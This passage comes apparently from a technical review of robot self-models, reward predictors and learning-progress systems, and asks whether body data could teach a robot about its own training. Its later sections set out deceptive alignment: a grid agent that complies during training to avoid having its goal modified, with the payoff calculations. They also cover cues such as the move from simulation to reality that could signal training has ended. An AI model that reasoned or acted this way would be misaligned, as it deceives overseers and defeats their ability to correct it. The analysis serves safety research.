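After one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction to a gait's predicted speed is its similarity to the tested gait multiplied by the error. If the map predicts 0.40 m/s for the tested gait and the damaged robot reaches only 0.10 m/s, the error is −0.30 m/s. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.38 m/s drops to 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.14 m/s. A very different gait, with a similarity of 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.33 m/s, drops only to 0.30 m/s and becomes the better candidate.

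The program also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 percent of the best speed predicted for any gait. For example, if the second gait reaches 0.28 m/s and no prediction is above 0.30 m/s, the search ends.

Cully and colleagues tested each condition 40 times, using eight separately built maps. The table gives speeds in metres per second, with medians for the gaits found using the map.

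| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found with the map |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to recover. Ninety percent of recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds. Koos and colleagues' T-Resilience had needed 25 trials and about 19 minutes, although it did not use two weeks of computing beforehand.

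The map clearly represents a score, and the robot uses it to decide what to try next. This robot never identifies the damage, unlike the 2006 robot, which inferred the shape of its body without any measure of walking. In one example, the robot had lost its middle left leg, and the gaits still predicted to be fast were mostly those that used that leg least. A person could guess the injury from the updated map, even though its entries are speeds and don't describe the limbs.

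### A policy with a label for better actions

In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence include information about score in the policy's input. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into movements. It controls two arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

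People judge whether each attempt succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. In a successful attempt, the value at each step is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. A separate network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction.

To judge an action, the program looks 50 steps ahead:

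A = (reward over 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

If the network expects 400 more steps now and, 50 steps later, expects 320 more, then A = −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot has taken 30 fewer steps than the network expected. The program compares A with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's recorded actions counted as positive. Corrections by a human operator always count as positive.

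The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is running, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces the kind of action that was paired with that label in training. Because the label is fixed, the value network is no longer needed.

Even so, the finished policy contains information about which actions score well. Amin and colleagues leave out the label in 30 percent of training examples, so the policy can also be run without one. By Bayes' rule,

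p(positive | a, o) / p(positive | o) = π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o)

where a is an action and o is what the robot observes. If a particular grasp has a probability of 0.30 with the positive label and 0.15 without any label, it is twice as likely as the average action in that situation to count as positive. The policy thus implies a rough prediction of score, although it has no separate output for one. In some tests, the program also used the difference between the two versions of the policy to push the robot's actions further towards those with positive labels.

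Compared with the same model before it had learned from its own attempts, the full method more than doubled successful tasks per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50 percent without any human corrections. In a stricter test, which counted a shirt as folded only if its collar faced up, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

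The label seems to have helped the policy make better use of the data. When the team trained on the same data with two other methods, including a version of proximal policy optimization, the robot completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour. More practice data could still explain part of these gains.

### Predicting a score and predicting its effect

All these predictors answer some version of the question of how well a behaviour will score. A model of training would have to answer a different question, which is how the score will change the controller. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights θ by the rule

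θ_new = θ + α Â ∇ log π(a|s)

where α sets the size of the change and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more probable. For the stumbling robot, a score predictor would estimate that the long step is worth 99.5 points and the short one 5.45. A model of training would predict that the probability of a long step is about to rise from 58 to 70 percent.

A robot could predict its reward without predicting whether learning will change its behavior. If two copies of the A1 had identical networks but only one was still learning, their reward networks would predict the same reward for a given state, and their critics would predict the same value. Neither prediction would reflect that the robot still learning may soon walk differently, while the other will not.

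The value function V(s) is the reward to expect from state s if the present policy stays in control, so it leaves out any later change to the policy. Dreamer likewise keeps the policy fixed throughout its 16-step predictions. No training takes place within those predictions, so a policy trained on them gains nothing by influencing its own later training. Amin and colleagues' value network estimates how well the policies that produced the data would do, not how well the next policy will.

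Cully and colleagues' robot is a partial exception. Its program keeps an estimate of uncertainty for every gait and can calculate how much a trial would reduce that uncertainty before running it, which is a simple prediction about the program's own learning. The prediction covers only how certain the map will become, and the map does not describe the rule for correcting it, which is fixed code.

Tharwat and colleagues knew that training changes a policy, but they did not train their steering module to predict that it might lose old skills. They expected that learning a new task would damage those skills, so they had the world model generate examples of the old tasks and penalised the module for changing its behaviour on them. Generating these examples required no reward. In one simulated test, a general-purpose policy lost 30.8 points on its earlier tasks without this protection and gained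 1.6 points with it.

Amin and colleagues' policy comes closest to receiving information about its training, because its input includes a label that comes from a judgement of recorded actions. But the input does not indicate where the label came from or that training uses it to change the policy. A good action by the robot and a correction by a human operator can carry the same label, and the positive label is the same in training and in use.

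A robot can use predicted scores to choose a fast gait or a reliable grasp. To choose an action because of how it would change the robot's later behaviour, the robot would also need to predict that change. These systems were tested on speed and success, which cannot show whether a large network has learned to make such a prediction internally, but none of their prediction losses measures it. Training a network to make this prediction would require records of how a controller changed after particular scores, and a loss that penalises incorrect predictions of that change.

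## Robots that model their own controller or their own learning

Researchers have built a few systems that predict how a controller would respond to altered inputs, or how much a robot's predictions will improve with practice. Most of these systems are for small networks or simple robots. Body self-models and reward networks are not trained to make either kind of prediction.

### Two controllers in one robot

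*Towards Self-reflecting Machines* (Zagal and Lipson, 2011) describes a wheeled robot with two controllers. Zagal and Lipson first presented the robot at a conference in 2009. An "innate" controller drives the robot, and a "reflective" controller models the innate one and filters its signals. The design follows a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who imagined a two-part artificial brain whose second part was connected only to the first.

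The robot moves among blue and red lights that circle at random. Its innate controller, a small network with 33 adjustable numbers, turns four light readings into two motor commands. An evolutionary search tuned these numbers so that the robot sought blue light and avoided red. Zagal and Lipson then reversed the scoring rule, making red light good and blue light bad, and the old behaviour scored about −644.

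The reflective controller begins by recording. While the robot runs with its old controller, the software stores the light readings, the motor commands and the reward at every moment. It then searches for a second network that gives the same commands for the same readings, by minimising

D(c) = ∫ |U_c(t) − U(t)| dt

where U(t) is the recorded command and U_c(t) is the command from candidate network c. The best candidate is a self-model of the controller. The search does not use the innate controller's weights or layout, only its inputs and outputs. After 100,000 rounds, the model drove the robot much as the original did, even in a test scenario that it had not been fitted to.

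Next, the software adds one filter between the light sensors and the innate controller, and another between that controller and the motors. Both filters are small networks that initially pass signals through almost unchanged. The software alters them and estimates the effect of each version from the recording:

f = Σ γ(t) ΔF(t) / Σ γ(t)

ΔF(t) is the recorded change in reward at time t. In the simpler of two versions, γ(t) is 1 if the filtered controller's command at time t would have been nearly the same as the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reward changed by +2, −1, +3 and −2 at four moments. A filter that matches the recorded commands at the first and third moments scores (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. One that matches at the second, third and fourth moments scores (−1 + 3 − 2)/3 = 0, so the first filter ranks higher. Random noise in the motor commands during recording helped, probably because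 it widened the range of commands recorded.

The input filter is the clearest example of why a model of the controller is useful. If a filter swaps the red and blue readings, the self-model can predict how the innate controller would respond to the swapped readings, which the recording doesn't show. Lipson gave this swap as an example of the robot's solutions in Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*.

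| Method | Trials | Score under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter, chosen from the recording | 4 | 56.2 ± 40 |
| Input filter, chosen from the recording | 4 | 35.8 ± 66 |
| Both filters, chosen from the recording | 10 | 60.3 ± 123 |
| Output filter, evolved by trying each version | 2,000 | 30.4 ± 55 |
| Innate controller, evolved again | 40,000 | 73.7 ± 80 |

The scores vary too much to rank the filters, but the reduction in trials is very large. Zagal and Lipson call the trials physical but describe the wheeled robot as simulated, so each trial was apparently one simulated run. The reversal was also a favourable test, because swapping the two colours turns the new problem back into the old one.

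It is less clear how much the self-model contributed. The output filter alone did about as well as both filters together, and in principle the software could have tested that filter on the recorded commands without any model. No comparison used the recording without the self-model, so much of the saving may come from reusing old experience.

The self-model predicts the controller's behaviour. Reward appears only in the recording, where the software uses it to choose a filter. The recording does not show who reversed the rule or why, and a sign error in the scoring program would have produced the same numbers.

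The reflective controller also meets the first section's definition of oversight, since it is software that observes a system's behaviour and can correct it. However, only the reflective controller has a model. The innate controller receives four light readings, filtered or not, and no information about the reflective controller. The innate controller's weights never change, so removing the filters restores the original behaviour, which Zagal and Lipson count as a safety advantage.

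The method would also work on another machine's controller. Scientific American reports that Lipson's team had one robot watch another spiral towards a light until the observer could predict the path well enough to lay a trap. The abstract of Lipson's talk (AAAS, 2011) presents modelling oneself and modelling other machines as similar abilities, and as steps towards self-awareness.

### Learning progress as a reward

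Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built robots whose only reward was an improvement in their own predictions. Earlier systems of this type had one learner that predicted what the robot would sense after an action and another that predicted how wrong the first would be.

Some of those systems chose the action with the largest expected error, assuming that the robot had the most to learn from it. But some things stay unpredictable however long a robot practises. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. It cannot predict how it will bounce without exact knowledge of its body and the wall, so it might keep running into the wall indefinitely.

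Their alternative is to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself. In simplified notation, learning progress is

L(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

where ē(t) is the average of the most recent squared prediction errors at time t, and τ is the time between the two averages. Typically, each average covers about 25 errors and τ is 15 steps. The example below uses three errors per average and a τ of three.

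| Activity | Earlier errors | Recent errors | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a toy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Running into a wall | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Standing still | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

A robot that seeks large errors would choose the wall, while one that seeks progress would choose the toy. Once its errors with the toy level off, the toy stops producing reward and the robot moves on.

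The program has to compare average errors from similar activities. If the robot stopped pushing the toy and stood still, its error would drop from 0.4 to 0.1 even though it had learned nothing. The program therefore divides the possible combinations of sensor readings and actions into regions, and splits a region when it contains too many examples. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The program usually chooses an action from the region with the highest recent progress, and sometimes chooses one at random.

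This design replaces the second learner, a network trained to predict future progress, with the simpler assumption that a region's latest progress will continue.

The first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot and a toy that responded to sound. At some pitches the toy moved randomly, at others it jumped to the robot, and at others it stopped. When the toy stopped, its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, because their effect was the easiest to predict. It then switched to those that made the toy stop, and rarely used those that made it move randomly. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the distance to the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

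The second test used an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a baby's play mat. The dog could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and five numbers set the details of these movements. Three yes-or-no readings indicated whether an object was in view, whether something was in the dog's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The dog received no reward for biting or bashing a toy.

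In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the dog began with random actions and then mostly looked around. Next it bit in all directions, and then it bashed in all directions. Later it looked repeatedly at one object, bit the toy it could bite, and finally bashed the toy it could set swinging.

A run on the real robot dog took hours, so the team recorded several thousand of its actions, fitted a model of the play mat to them, and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. In 34 percent of runs, the simulated dog progressed from looking to unsuccessful biting and bashing, and then to successful biting and bashing. It had a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and of repeated successful bashing in 78 percent.

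The order of the stages partly reflects how the movements were designed. Looking takes two numbers to specify, biting three and bashing four, and Oudeyer and colleagues note that the dog usually took them up in that order.

This robot chooses actions for their expected effect on its own learning, which the reward predictors in the previous section did only partly, if at all. But it estimates only how much its prediction error will fall. It does not predict what its predictors will learn or which activities it will prefer afterwards. It also has no separate measure of failure at a task, so a bite that misses the toy counts as a success if the predictor predicted the miss.

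The designers chose learning progress as the objective, and the formula is fixed code. They also describe adding other rewards to it, including rewards from outside the robot, with set weights. Changing those weights would change what the robot pursues, but the error lists would contain no record of the change or the reason for it.

In one comparison, the team paused the simulated robot's learning after every 100 actions, tested its predictions on stored examples, and then let learning resume. The lists include errors only from actions the robot carries out, so these tests added nothing to them. If the team had stopped learning while the robot kept acting, its errors would have stopped falling and its progress would have dropped to around zero. Progress is also zero when the robot has mastered an activity or when the activity is pure noise, so this number alone would not be enough to show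 that someone had switched learning off.

### Predicting the effect of switching off units

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, models the inside of a network instead of its behaviour or errors. The study, published in August, involves no robot. Its main experiments use an artificial circuit of 24 units that turns 12 random numbers into a probability. Tomaszewski gave each unit a role but hid the roles from the learning program.

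The program switches off one or two units and measures how much the output changes:

C = average of (p₀ − p₁)² / variance of p₀

Here p₀ is the intact circuit's output and p₁ is the output with the units off. For two units i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j off) − C(i off) − C(j off)

Suppose two units can replace each other. Switching off either one might give a C of 0.01, and switching off both might give 0.30, so J is 0.28. If two units work only as a pair, switching off either one does as much damage as switching off both. C might then be 0.20 in all three cases, which makes J −0.20.

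The program learns from a sample of such trials to predict C for pairs it has not tried. Tomaszewski froze the program's predictions before measuring the true effects on these pairs. In 30 new versions of the circuit, increasing the number of sampled pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. A rule for choosing informative pairs did no better than random choice. The 2006 robot, by contrast, had learned its body more accurately when it chose its test movements.

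The program also had to choose which of six pairs of units could be switched off with the least effect. The table gives regret, which is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst, for the self-model and for a simple rule that adds up the measured effects of single units.

| Type of choice | Simple addition | Learned self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Involving units that can replace each other | 0.329 | 0.012 |
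| Involving units that work only as a pair | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| Other pairs | 0.006 | 0.211 |
| Average | 0.286 | 0.261 |

Random choice had an average regret of 0.383, so the self-model's predictions were useful. But its overall advantage over simple addition could be due to chance. It was clearly better than addition only when two units could replace each other, and it was much worse for ordinary pairs. In a separate experiment, it failed to identify units that work only as a pair, getting the sign of their interaction right in 18 percent of cases.

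Results on trained image classifiers were mixed too. A similar model chose which units to duplicate as backups before the network was damaged. On pictures of clothing, its choices gave 0.55 percentage points higher accuracy after damage than choices based on directly testing a few candidates. On a harder set of photographs, the difference was 0.03 points over 82 runs, which is effectively zero.

Scale is another difficulty. The circuit has 276 possible pairs of units, while the three hidden layers of the Go1's policy have 896 units and about 401,000 pairs. Bongard raised the same problem about Lipson's robots in Scientific American in 2011, asking whether machines with far more than a dozen moving parts could still have good self-models.

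The phrase "experimenting on themselves" could also mislead, because in the main experiments fixed code selects the units to switch off and a separate program based on decision trees learns from the results. The 24-unit circuit receives no information about either process. Tomaszewski uses "self-knowledge" to mean only the ability to predict the effects of switching units off, and explicitly excludes introspection and awareness.

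The program models internal structure, meaning which units the output depends on. The measure C is a squared difference, so it does not show whether a change improves the circuit's answers or makes them worse. The program never receives the correct answers, so its predictions contain nothing about what the circuit is for or what would happen if it failed.

Tomaszewski built the circuit by hand, so the self-model in these experiments also had no training of the circuit to represent. The same method could be applied to training if the program recorded scored weight updates instead of switched-off units. The resulting model would represent one part of training, but would still leave out the people who set the score.

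## Why body data do not teach a robot about its training or oversight

Body self-models contain nothing about training or oversight because they learn only from data about the body. A larger model trained on the same data would also lack this information.

### What training knowledge requires

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define situational awareness for language models, but their definition also fits other trained systems. A system is situationally aware if:

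1. it knows in technical detail how people develop systems like it, including the training, testing and deployment stages
2. it can recognise which of these stages it is in
3. it holds both of these as knowledge about itself

The paper explains the last condition with an imaginary case of amnesia. Brad Pitt wakes up unable to remember who he is and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He now knows this about Brad Pitt, but he won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

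Similarly, if Dowdy and Chagas Vaz stored their entire training code on the Go1's computer, the policy would still meet none of the three conditions, because its 48 inputs don't include the file. The humanoid that learned to pick out its own silhouette comes closer to the third condition, since its software links a set of joint angles to one of two visible bodies. But that link contains no information about how the robot was developed.

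A system might need less than full technical knowledge to act on the fact that it is in training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe a hypothetical problem that they call deceptive alignment. A trained system has a different goal from the one its training rewards, but it behaves as training rewards so that training will not change its goal. They propose three conditions for this:

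1. The system's goal extends across parameter updates, meaning the changes that training makes to its weights.
2. The system can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some model of that objective.
3. The system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

The system meets the second condition if it has a model of the pressure that training puts on it. It doesn't have to know about the training algorithm.

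### An agent that waits for training to end

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after the first and second. If the agent makes a suboptimal move in either of those two, its goal becomes A from then on.

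If the agent goes to B in the first episode, it reaches B only once, because training changes its goal and it goes to A in the other four. If it instead goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

The result depends on all three conditions. If the agent's goal covered only the current episode, going to B would yield one visit and going to A none, so it would go to B immediately. If it didn't know that going to B leads to modification, it would expect five visits to B from going there every time and only three from waiting. If modification could follow every episode, no plan would reach B more than once, so waiting would gain nothing.

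Hubinger and colleagues assume that the agent knows all the relevant facts. The table lists these facts and marks which ones a body self-model could supply.

| What the agent has to know | Could a body self-model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Where it is and how its movements change its position | Yes, if the model predicts the motion of the whole body |
| Where the two corners are | No, but a map or camera could |
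| Its goal is B, counted over all five episodes | No, a planner or policy would hold the goal |
| Training rewards reaching A quickly | No |
| Going to B during training changes its goal to A | No |
| The changed goal lasts through all later episodes | No |
| There are five episodes, and modification stops after the second | No |
| Which episode it is in now | Only if the episodes differ physically |

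The agent could do without the last fact. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent unable to tell the episodes apart could still gamble by going to B at random. Suppose that it goes to B with probability p in every episode until training changes its goal. The expected number of visits is

p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)² = 5p − 7p² + 3p³

The first two terms cover a visit to B in the first or second episode, which ends all later visits. The third covers an agent that gets through training unchanged. The total is highest at p = 5/9, where it is about 1.13, compared with exactly 1 for an agent that always tries to reach B. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in loses nearly all the benefit of waiting, but still has a small incentive to wait.

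A body self-model supplies the first fact and perhaps a clue about the last. The facts in between are about how the agent's behaviour relates to its later goals, and measurements of limb position do not contain that information.

### The argument from training data

The reason can be set out in three premises.

1. Training pushes a model to represent a fact only if doing so helps to lower the model's loss.
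2. The loss of a body self-model measures errors in the body's predicted shape, position or motion.
3. In data from motor babbling, reward, weight updates and overseers make no difference to what the body does once its state and the motor command are given.

It follows that the loss gives the model no reason to represent reward, weight updates or overseers. In symbols, the third premise is

p(s′ | s, a, c) = p(s′ | s, a)

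where s is the body's present state, a is the command, s′ is the next state, and c is any fact about reward, updates or overseers. If this equation holds, adding c to the model's inputs cannot improve the best possible prediction. With a shoulder angle of 0° and an elbow angle of 90°, the intact two-link arm puts its fingertip at (30, 20), whether a program scores that position at 0 or 100 and whether anyone is watching. A larger network can get closer to the best prediction, but the best prediction does not depend on c.

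Text, unlike body data, can teach a model about its own training. Cotra (2023), in *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, argues that training on broad data creates a "loss gradient" towards situational awareness, because a model that understands its own training has more chances to predict well. Berglund and colleagues give an example. Suppose engineers remove any document from the training text that shares a run of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with an earlier one, and the text also includes a paper describing this rule. If a document matches an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, a model that applies the rule to its own training can predict that the next token will differ. They add that a model might learn the pattern from many examples before it could benefit from the paper.

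The weakest premise is that networks learn only what lowers their loss, because they sometimes learn other things too. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a language model might come to represent itself as a language model because this simplifies its picture of the world, even if its predictions don't improve. But such a model has read a great deal about language models. The network that Chen and colleagues trained on their robot arm received only points in space and joint angles, so it had no facts about training to connect to itself.

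The third premise can also fail, since people sometimes affect a robot's movements while it is collecting data. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, drove a small six-legged robot with random commands, but a safety policy kept it from leaving the test area. Oversight, in this case by software, affected the recordings because the commands near the edge were not purely random. But a body model receives the command as an input and predicts only the motion that follows, so it doesn't need to represent why the command was given. A model trained to predict the commands could predict them better by representing the boundary.

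If a person had instead picked the robot up whenever it reached the edge, even a body model would predict better by learning that the robot leaves the ground at certain positions. It could do this without representing a person who has a reason for intervening, just as the humanoid's monitor predicted whether the humanoid would stay upright after a stop without representing who pressed the button.

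### Changing the reward and keeping the body

The argument suggests a test, though it is a thought experiment and not an established method. An experimenter would keep the robot's body and recorded movements the same, change the reward, retrain everything, and check whether the learned model changed by more than it normally varies between training runs.

If the team had rewarded the 2006 robot for moving backwards, the search would have produced a different gait from the same simulated body. The self-model would not have changed, because distance travelled played no part in fitting it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues came close to testing this when they used one self-model to train policies for walking and for jumping.

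A test of whether a self-model represents reward has to keep the recorded movements the same, because reward can affect the model through the data. A robot rewarded for jumping will spend more time in the air, and a self-model trained on those movements will predict landings better. That improvement would come from the extra landings in the data, so it would not be evidence that the model represents reward.

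In Rapid Motor Adaptation, the summary z could change with the reward, because reinforcement learning trains the encoder that produces it, as Gurram and colleagues also note. If the A1 were rewarded for standing still on flat ground, friction would hardly affect the score and the encoder could leave it out. If it were rewarded for sprinting, z would probably include friction.

Even so, z need not represent reward itself. The encoder's 17 inputs could be identical at two moments when the robot is walking at 1 m/s, even if the user has requested 1 m/s at one moment and a standstill at the other. z would then be the same at both moments despite different scores, so it can't contain the current score. It might still correlate with the average score, since a heavy load changes z and also makes a high score harder to earn. If a probe found this correlation, load alone could explain it.

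The world model in DayDreamer gives a clear positive result, since its training includes predicting reward.

| Learned model | Could it change if only the reward changed? | Does it represent reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated body of the 2006 robot | No | No |
| Self-model used for walking and jumping | No | No |
| Summary z in Rapid Motor Adaptation | Yes | Not necessarily |
| World model in DayDreamer | Yes | Yes |

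Engineers could test for training and oversight in a similar way, by doubling the policy's learning rate or putting a different person in charge of the emergency stop. If the recorded movements stayed the same, the 2006 method would fit the same body model.

The test can miss general knowledge that does not depend on the reward in use. A language model trained on text about reinforcement learning keeps that knowledge whichever reward a robot's engineers choose. An unchanged model is therefore good evidence only if its training data were limited to the robot's own body.

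### Could a robot learn the effects of its own updates?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system could learn about parameter updates "like any other element of the dynamics", without an explicit model of the training algorithm. It could treat each updated version as a successor rather than as itself, and learn how its present behaviour affects that successor.

This matters little for the Go1, whose weights were frozen before it was put into use, but more for a robot that keeps learning, such as the A1 in DayDreamer. Suppose a model had to predict where the A1 would be in ten minutes without receiving its future commands. The robot walks better as updates accumulate, so a model that tracked the updates would predict better than one that assumed fixed behaviour. The third premise fails here because the model no longer receives the commands. For a model that does receive each command,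 a policy update changes which commands arrive but not how the body responds to them.

Nagabandi and colleagues built a body model whose own updates are part of its training. Their network predicts the six-legged robot's next state, and its weights change at every time step while the robot is in use. In simplified notation, one update is

θ′ = θ − ψ ∇E_past(θ)

where θ stands for the starting weights, E_past is the prediction error over the most recent steps, and ψ sets the size of the change. An ordinary model would learn weights that predict well as they are. This one learns starting weights that predict well after the update:

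minimise over θ and ψ: average of E_next(θ′)

E_next is the error over the steps that come next.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows the effect. It predicts speed as θ times the command. The correct θ is 1.0 for the intact robot and 0.6 for one with a missing leg. In this example, θ starts at 0.8, the command is 1 and the step size ψ is 0.25. For the robot with a missing leg, the squared error is (0.8 − 0.6)² and its slope is 0.4, so one update moves θ to 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, which halves the error in θ. If training also adjusts ψ, it can raise ψ to 0.5, and one update then takes θ exactly to 0.6 for the robot with a missing leg and exactly to 1.0 for the intact robot.

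On the real robot, the model learned from about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. Its inputs were 24 numbers describing the robot's state and two commands, one for the legs on each side. On those surfaces it did about as well as an ordinary model. Nagabandi and colleagues report that the robot followed the desired path much better with this model than with the ordinary one in conditions that were not in the training data, including a missing leg, a slope and a load to pull. The model also beat an ordinary model that was updated in the same way but had not been trained for such updates, so preparing the weights for change helped beyond the effect of the updates alone.

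This is the strongest robot example for the objection, because training selected the starting weights based on how a later update would change them. But that update reduces errors in predicting motion. The network has no output that predicts how its weights will change, and the update rule is fixed code outside the network. The software also resets the weights to their starting values after every step, so no changes accumulate that the model could learn to influence. The reward goes separately to a planner, which uses it with the updated model to choose a command. Random commands produced all the training data for the real robot, so a different reward would not have changed the starting weights.

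Training can also favour behaviour that raises later reward, even when the system doesn't represent training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learning algorithm optimised only the present reward, so it should have taught the agent to defect, and when used on its own, it almost always did.

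Krueger and colleagues then trained groups of agents in parallel and added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of agents from the best 20 percent. Agents in large groups now often cooperated. The outer loop compared rewards that partly depended on earlier choices, so it favoured agents that had given up some reward beforehand. When the program kept moving agents between copies of the environment, the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent, and cooperation fell to nearly its earlier level in most settings.

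The policy in this experiment is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, so it cannot contain a model of rewards or training. Something similar could happen with robots. If engineers trained a group of them in rooms that nobody tidied and kept copying the fastest, the process might select robots that push obstacles aside early on, even if no robot predicted that it would be copied.

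A robot's experience can include the effects of its own updates, and a learner could in principle learn that pattern. Engineers can't infer that a robot knows about its training from behaviour that suits the training process, since selection alone can produce such behaviour.

Deceptive alignment would still require a goal that extends across updates. Hubinger and colleagues think such a goal is most likely to arise when the training setup requires one, for example because actions have permanent consequences across episodes. The usual walking simulation returns the robot to a starting pose after each attempt, which removes most such consequences.

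### Could a controller tell simulation from reality?

Hubinger and colleagues list several differences that a system might use to detect that its training is over. One is the move from a simulated environment to the real world. Another is the end of parameter updates, which a system might notice if some internal state carried over from one step to the next. A robot trained in simulation goes through both changes when engineers install its policy.

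Some physical differences between the simulator and the real world are large, such as the extra bounce in the bicycle-wheeled robot's real tyres, so a policy with memory could plausibly contain a signal that differs between the two.

But nothing in ordinary training would teach the policy what that signal means. Eysenbach and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two sets of dynamics using labelled examples of both. A policy trained only in simulation gets no examples from reality. Everything it encounters in training is simulated, so being simulated can't help explain any difference in its rewards. When the policy later runs on the physical robot, nothing it has learned connects an unusually bouncy tyre with having left simulation. Domain randomisation makes the signal even harder to interpret, because the policy has already practised in thousands of simulated worlds with different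 physics.

A robot also cannot infer whether it is being trained from whether it is in a simulator. The A1 robot in DayDreamer learned to walk in an hour, with all its training in the real world, and engineers commonly test a finished policy in a simulator without changing its weights.

If a controller did learn to recognise the simulator, it would meet part of Berglund and colleagues' second condition, because it would have a signal that often goes with a stage of development. This corresponds to the last row of the table in the grid example, where knowing that it is in the third episode doesn't help the agent unless it also knows that modification stopped after the second.

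The objection therefore matters most for a system that learns about training from another source. Such a system could use a difference in friction or bounce to infer which stage it is in. A robot controlled by a language model might combine the two kinds of information, whereas a standard walking policy has only the physical information.

### Is detecting damage already detecting modification?

A robot with a body self-model can detect damage because the model's prediction error grows. Retraining also changes a robot, so damage detection might look like a first step towards detecting retraining.

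The method detects only changes that affect what the model predicts. Suppose engineers retrain the two-link arm's policy so that the arm reaches for different objects. When the joints are at 0° and 90°, the fingertip is still at (30, 20), where the body model predicts, so the prediction error stays at zero however much the policy has changed.

Retraining the body model would change its error, but so would repairing the arm, and the error alone would not show which had happened. After the forearm breaks, the model's error in that pose is 5 cm. The error falls to zero if the software changes the modelled forearm length, l2, from 20 cm to 15 cm, or if a technician fits a new 20 cm forearm.

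A repair is a deliberate change that a person makes to a robot. Avtges and colleagues write that the method they used on their soft wrist makes "no distinctions" between damage and repair. If an accident and a repair changed the wrist's forces in the same way, the software would make the same adjustment, so it can adapt to a repair without representing the technician who made it.

A body model can still be useful to the people who oversee a robot. Chen and colleagues note that identifying the type of damage helps when the robot needs a hardware repair. The person reading the diagnosis knows what it is for, and the robot needs no model of that person to produce it.

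The objection is right that the method would detect retraining if the model predicted the controller's commands instead of the body's motion. Zagal and Lipson's robot had a model of this kind. The stumbling robot's policy takes a long step 58 percent of the time. If an update raised this to 70 percent, the predictions of a model fitted before the update would no longer match the robot's choices, and the difference would become clear over enough stumbles. The software could then report that the controller had changed. A corrupted memory chip could produce the same difference, so identifying training as the cause would also require information about the scores and the updates that followed them.

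## Robots controlled by language models

Language models learn from text that includes papers on reinforcement learning, manuals for particular robots and articles about how companies train language models. A robot controlled by a language model therefore uses software trained on information about far more than the robot's own body. Whether facts about training can affect the robot's movements depends partly on how engineers divide the work between the language model and the software that moves the limbs.

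### A planner with a separate controller

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had several language models steer a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot through a ready-made walking policy. The language model sends three numbers, for forward, sideways and turning speed, and the policy converts them into joint movements. The language model occasionally receives a picture from the robot's forward camera.

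Speed is one reason for this division. Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while the language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

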